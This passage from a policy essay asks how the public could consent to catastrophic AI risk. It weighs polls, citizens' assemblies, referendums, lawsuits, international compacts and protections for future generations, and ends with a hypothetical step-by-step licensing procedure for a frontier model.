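Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Europe's strict version of such rules is due to take effect on December 9, 2026. Liability works for a faulty product that injures a few hundred people, but it can't remedy extinction, and it doesn't require anyone's agreement beforehand.

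Legislators have reason to hire their own experts and choose the limits themselves, because companies might capture the process. Having no limits would not solve this problem, since the companies would then control the decision completely.

### Public buy-in and opinion polls

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for more than the approval of representatives. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically all mental tasks, until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably.

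The second condition requires the public's agreement even if the scientists are satisfied. Consent should work this way, since a doctor needs a patient's permission even for a safe operation. But the statement does not specify how to measure public buy-in. Someone would have to choose the question, the majority required, and whose votes count.

Opinion polls cannot establish a population's consent to a catastrophic risk. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These polls measured attitudes to AI in general, not whether people would accept a particular risk. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want a model that could cure their cancer, and someone who isn't worried might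 refuse a one-in-a-million risk of extinction if asked about it directly. People can also consent to a risk that concerns them, as astronauts do when they fly despite concerns about their heat shields.

Consent also has to change what other people are allowed to do. A surgeon who operates after a patient refuses has committed an assault. Polls don't have this effect, because the people who answer them aren't authorising anything. An unfavourable result is bad publicity for a company, but the company is still allowed to release its model.

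If a developer makes the weaker claim that the public has quietly accepted the risk, the polls are still useful evidence against it. Nearly two-thirds of Americans think the industry should move more slowly.

Using AI products does not amount to consent either. Many people use them because their employer expects it, and a company's terms of service do not state the chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe. Closing an account would not make users any safer, so keeping it open is not evidence that they accept the danger.

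### Citizens' assemblies and referendums

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot, usually to match the population in age, sex and region. Its members hear from and question experts who disagree, then discuss the problem and vote. In 2016, Ireland asked an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its ban on abortion. They recommended changing the law, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. This process gave a small group time to study the question while still letting everyone else refuse its recommendation.

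In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, consulted the public on a much easier question than whether to accept catastrophic risk. They invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for how a chatbot should behave, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. This showed that a company can ask the public and use the answers. But the participants weren't asked whether the model's risks were worth taking, and Anthropic was free to disregard their answers.

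A small assembly will also miss some people. If a group makes up 2% of the population and the organisers choose 100 people purely at random, the chance that nobody from that group takes part is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but they must first decide which ones matter. An assembly is therefore better suited to advising on a limit than to consenting for everyone.

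Austria held a referendum on a dangerous technology in November 1978, asking voters whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, a margin of some 30,000 votes, and the plant never opened. Turnout was 64%, so the no voters made up about a third of the electorate. They had a real power to refuse, because their vote stopped the plant even though the government had already spent the money and wanted to go ahead.

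But the vote could not protect Austrians from other countries' reactors. Eight years later, the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union spread radioactive fallout over much of Austria. A referendum on AI in a single country would have the same limitation.

### Refusal through the courts

People who have no vote on a release can sometimes ask a court to stop it. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits base their complaint partly on the companies' own warnings that their technology could one day destroy humanity, and argue that no other industry may treat its unsafe products as "inevitable".

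The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They call five practices unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A judge who agreed could issue an injunction ordering the companies to stop, without waiting for a disaster. As of November 13, no court had ruled and none of the companies had filed a response.

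Since 2004, the law has required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, so a person whose only complaint is that a model might kill them may not be able to sue. An injunction would also bind only the companies named in the suit, so developers in China or France could continue, as could an American company that the nonprofits had not sued.

In September, by contrast, plaintiffs in another suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which might harm paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Earlier that month, the New York State Assembly (2026) had published a letter urging the companies to negotiate such an agreement and have outsiders verify it, because AI was likely to move faster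 than governments could. Companies may therefore be sued whether they slow down together or continue. A law requiring them all to slow down would largely remove this problem.

Courts are better than polls or public comment at making companies explain themselves, because a case that gets far enough can force executives to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. But a judge decides only whether a company has broken the law, so a win for the companies would not mean that the public had consented to the risk.

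### People in other countries

The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If Congress licensed a frontier model, it would also be accepting a risk for the other 96%, who cannot vote its members out. If standing to consent for people depends on whether they can appoint the decision-makers, hold them to account and remove them, Congress has no more standing to consent for a family in Kenya than Anthropic's board does.

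States already impose risks across borders, such as those from rockets and nuclear reactors. International law usually requires them to inform and consult the countries affected. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, for example, a country planning a nuclear plant that could seriously harm its neighbours must notify them, share its assessment and take their comments into account, but they cannot veto the plant.

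Britain wants to start something like this for AI. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which advises the government on frontier models. In it, the institute said companies were using AI to build their next models, and that how far this would go was "highly uncertain" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

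Disclosure would be valuable because a government that learned of a dangerous model before its release could warn its hospitals, protect its networks and object in time. Countries that trusted the same independent checks would also not each need to build their own laboratory.

The central principle of keeping humans in control does not rule out misuse, since a model that helps a terrorist design a virus is under human control the whole time. Nor does it limit how large a risk the humans in control may take. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Burnham's statement, OpenAI's leaders propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits would restrict the machines more directly, but somebody would still have to set them and decide who could enforce them.

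Nuclear power offers a more developed model. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets common safety standards and inspects nuclear facilities, while each country licenses its own reactors. Behrens and Özcan point out that many of the standards are not binding. A similar compact would let other countries learn about a risk and argue against it. Their citizens would be consenting through it only if their governments could refuse the risk, and no country with a leading AI company has offered other governments that power.

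### Children and future generations

Parents normally decide for their children, but their authority is limited. US rules on medical research generally let parents expose a child to a substantial risk only if the child may benefit directly. A legislature could apply the same test to an AI release. A model that would give today's children decades of better medicine might pass, but one that mainly made advertising cheaper would not.

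Nobody can appoint a representative on behalf of people who do not exist yet, but a government can give someone the duty to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but cannot veto them. The commissioner's advice does not amount to consent from future generations, but it makes them harder to overlook.

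Philosophers disagree about whether extinction caused by AI would wrong the future generations who would never exist. If people survived but permanently lost control of AI, their descendants would have to live with a decision they could not reverse. A sensible rule would therefore require more agreement for an irreversible decision than for one the next parliament could undo, just as many countries require more than a simple majority to change the constitution.

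### The cost of asking

Asking people takes time, and some of them may die in the meantime. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls. For the imaginary medical model that would save 100,000 lives a year, a 90-day review could cost

100,000 × 90/365 ≈ 25,000 lives.

That would be worthwhile if the review cut the chance of the model killing everyone by more than about 1 in 320,000, but a terrible waste if the model was harmless. Hospitals and laboratories could avoid much of the loss by using the model under supervision during the review, as some patients now receive medicines that regulators have not yet approved.

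Another objection is that most voters know little about AI. This would be a serious problem if they had to estimate the risk of a particular model, which even experts find hard, but they would be deciding how much danger to accept and for what benefits. People who cannot explain how a reactor works can still have a reasonable view on whether they want one next door. If the public does not decide, the choice is left to a few well-informed people who stand to make a great deal of money from it. Voters may still decide badly, out of fear or enthusiasm, which is a good reason to have an assembly study the question first.

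The last objection is that developers elsewhere may not wait. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Suppose a country's best developer is 120 days ahead of its closest foreign rival, and each new model needs a 90-day review that the rival avoids. The first review cuts the lead to 30 days, and the second puts the rival ahead. This assumes that the developer does nothing useful while it waits and that the rival gains nothing from copying its work, so the real effect could be smaller or larger.

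This is a strong reason to keep reviews short and to seek an agreement with China, but it does not justify skipping the review at home, where a law would delay all domestic competitors equally. Amodei also wants to stop advanced chips from reaching China, which would lengthen the lead and make time for a review. A government that believes it must take a risk to stay ahead of a rival can say so publicly and ask its legislature to approve the risk for that reason.

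### One release, step by step

Suppose a country has adopted the more useful parts of these procedures, and a developer wants to release the medical model. The figures are again invented.

Before the model is built, a citizens' assembly spends several weekends deciding how much risk to accept. It recommends that all the frontier models in use should together add no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. The legislature adopts this limit, though it could have chosen another if it had explained why. For loss of control, the law requires proof of particular safeguards instead of setting a numerical limit.

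The developer needs a licence to start training. The regulator's evaluators work inside the company, and a levy on the whole industry funds salaries competitive with the developer's. When training ends, the regulator has 90 days to examine the model. If it needs longer, the release is postponed and the regulator has to explain the delay to the legislature. Twenty hospitals use the model under supervision in the meantime.

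The regulator has allotted this model a tenth of the national limit, or 1 in a million a year. The developer estimates the risk of a biological attack at between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 2 million. The regulator uses the higher figure, which is half the allotment. Because that is more than a tenth of the allotment, the decision goes to a minister, just as riskier nuclear launches need more senior approval.

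Before the minister signs, the regulator publishes a short statement in ordinary language. It gives the estimate, lists the dangers that nobody could estimate, and describes who is likely to benefit, with a separate section on children. Anyone can object within 30 days, and the regulator must answer the main objections. Other governments receive the same statement and, in confidence, the technical evidence. If a government shows that the model endangers its people in a way the regulator missed, the approval process pauses until the regulator has dealt with the danger.

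The minister can accept only the risk that has been measured. This is the first model at a new level of ability, so the legislature must vote on it as well. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a similar role for Congress when the US government itself deploys a powerful AI system, loosely modelled on Senate confirmation of senior officials. Later models at the same level need approval only from the regulator and, if their risk is high enough, the minister, so the legislature might hold one or two such votes a year.

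Anyone exposed to the risk can ask a court to check that the officials followed the law, without having to prove a financial loss. The licence lasts for a year, but it ends sooner if a near miss proves that one of the developer's claims was false. The developer must then switch the model off. Developers can't switch off a model that people have downloaded, so releasing one for download needs a two-thirds vote.
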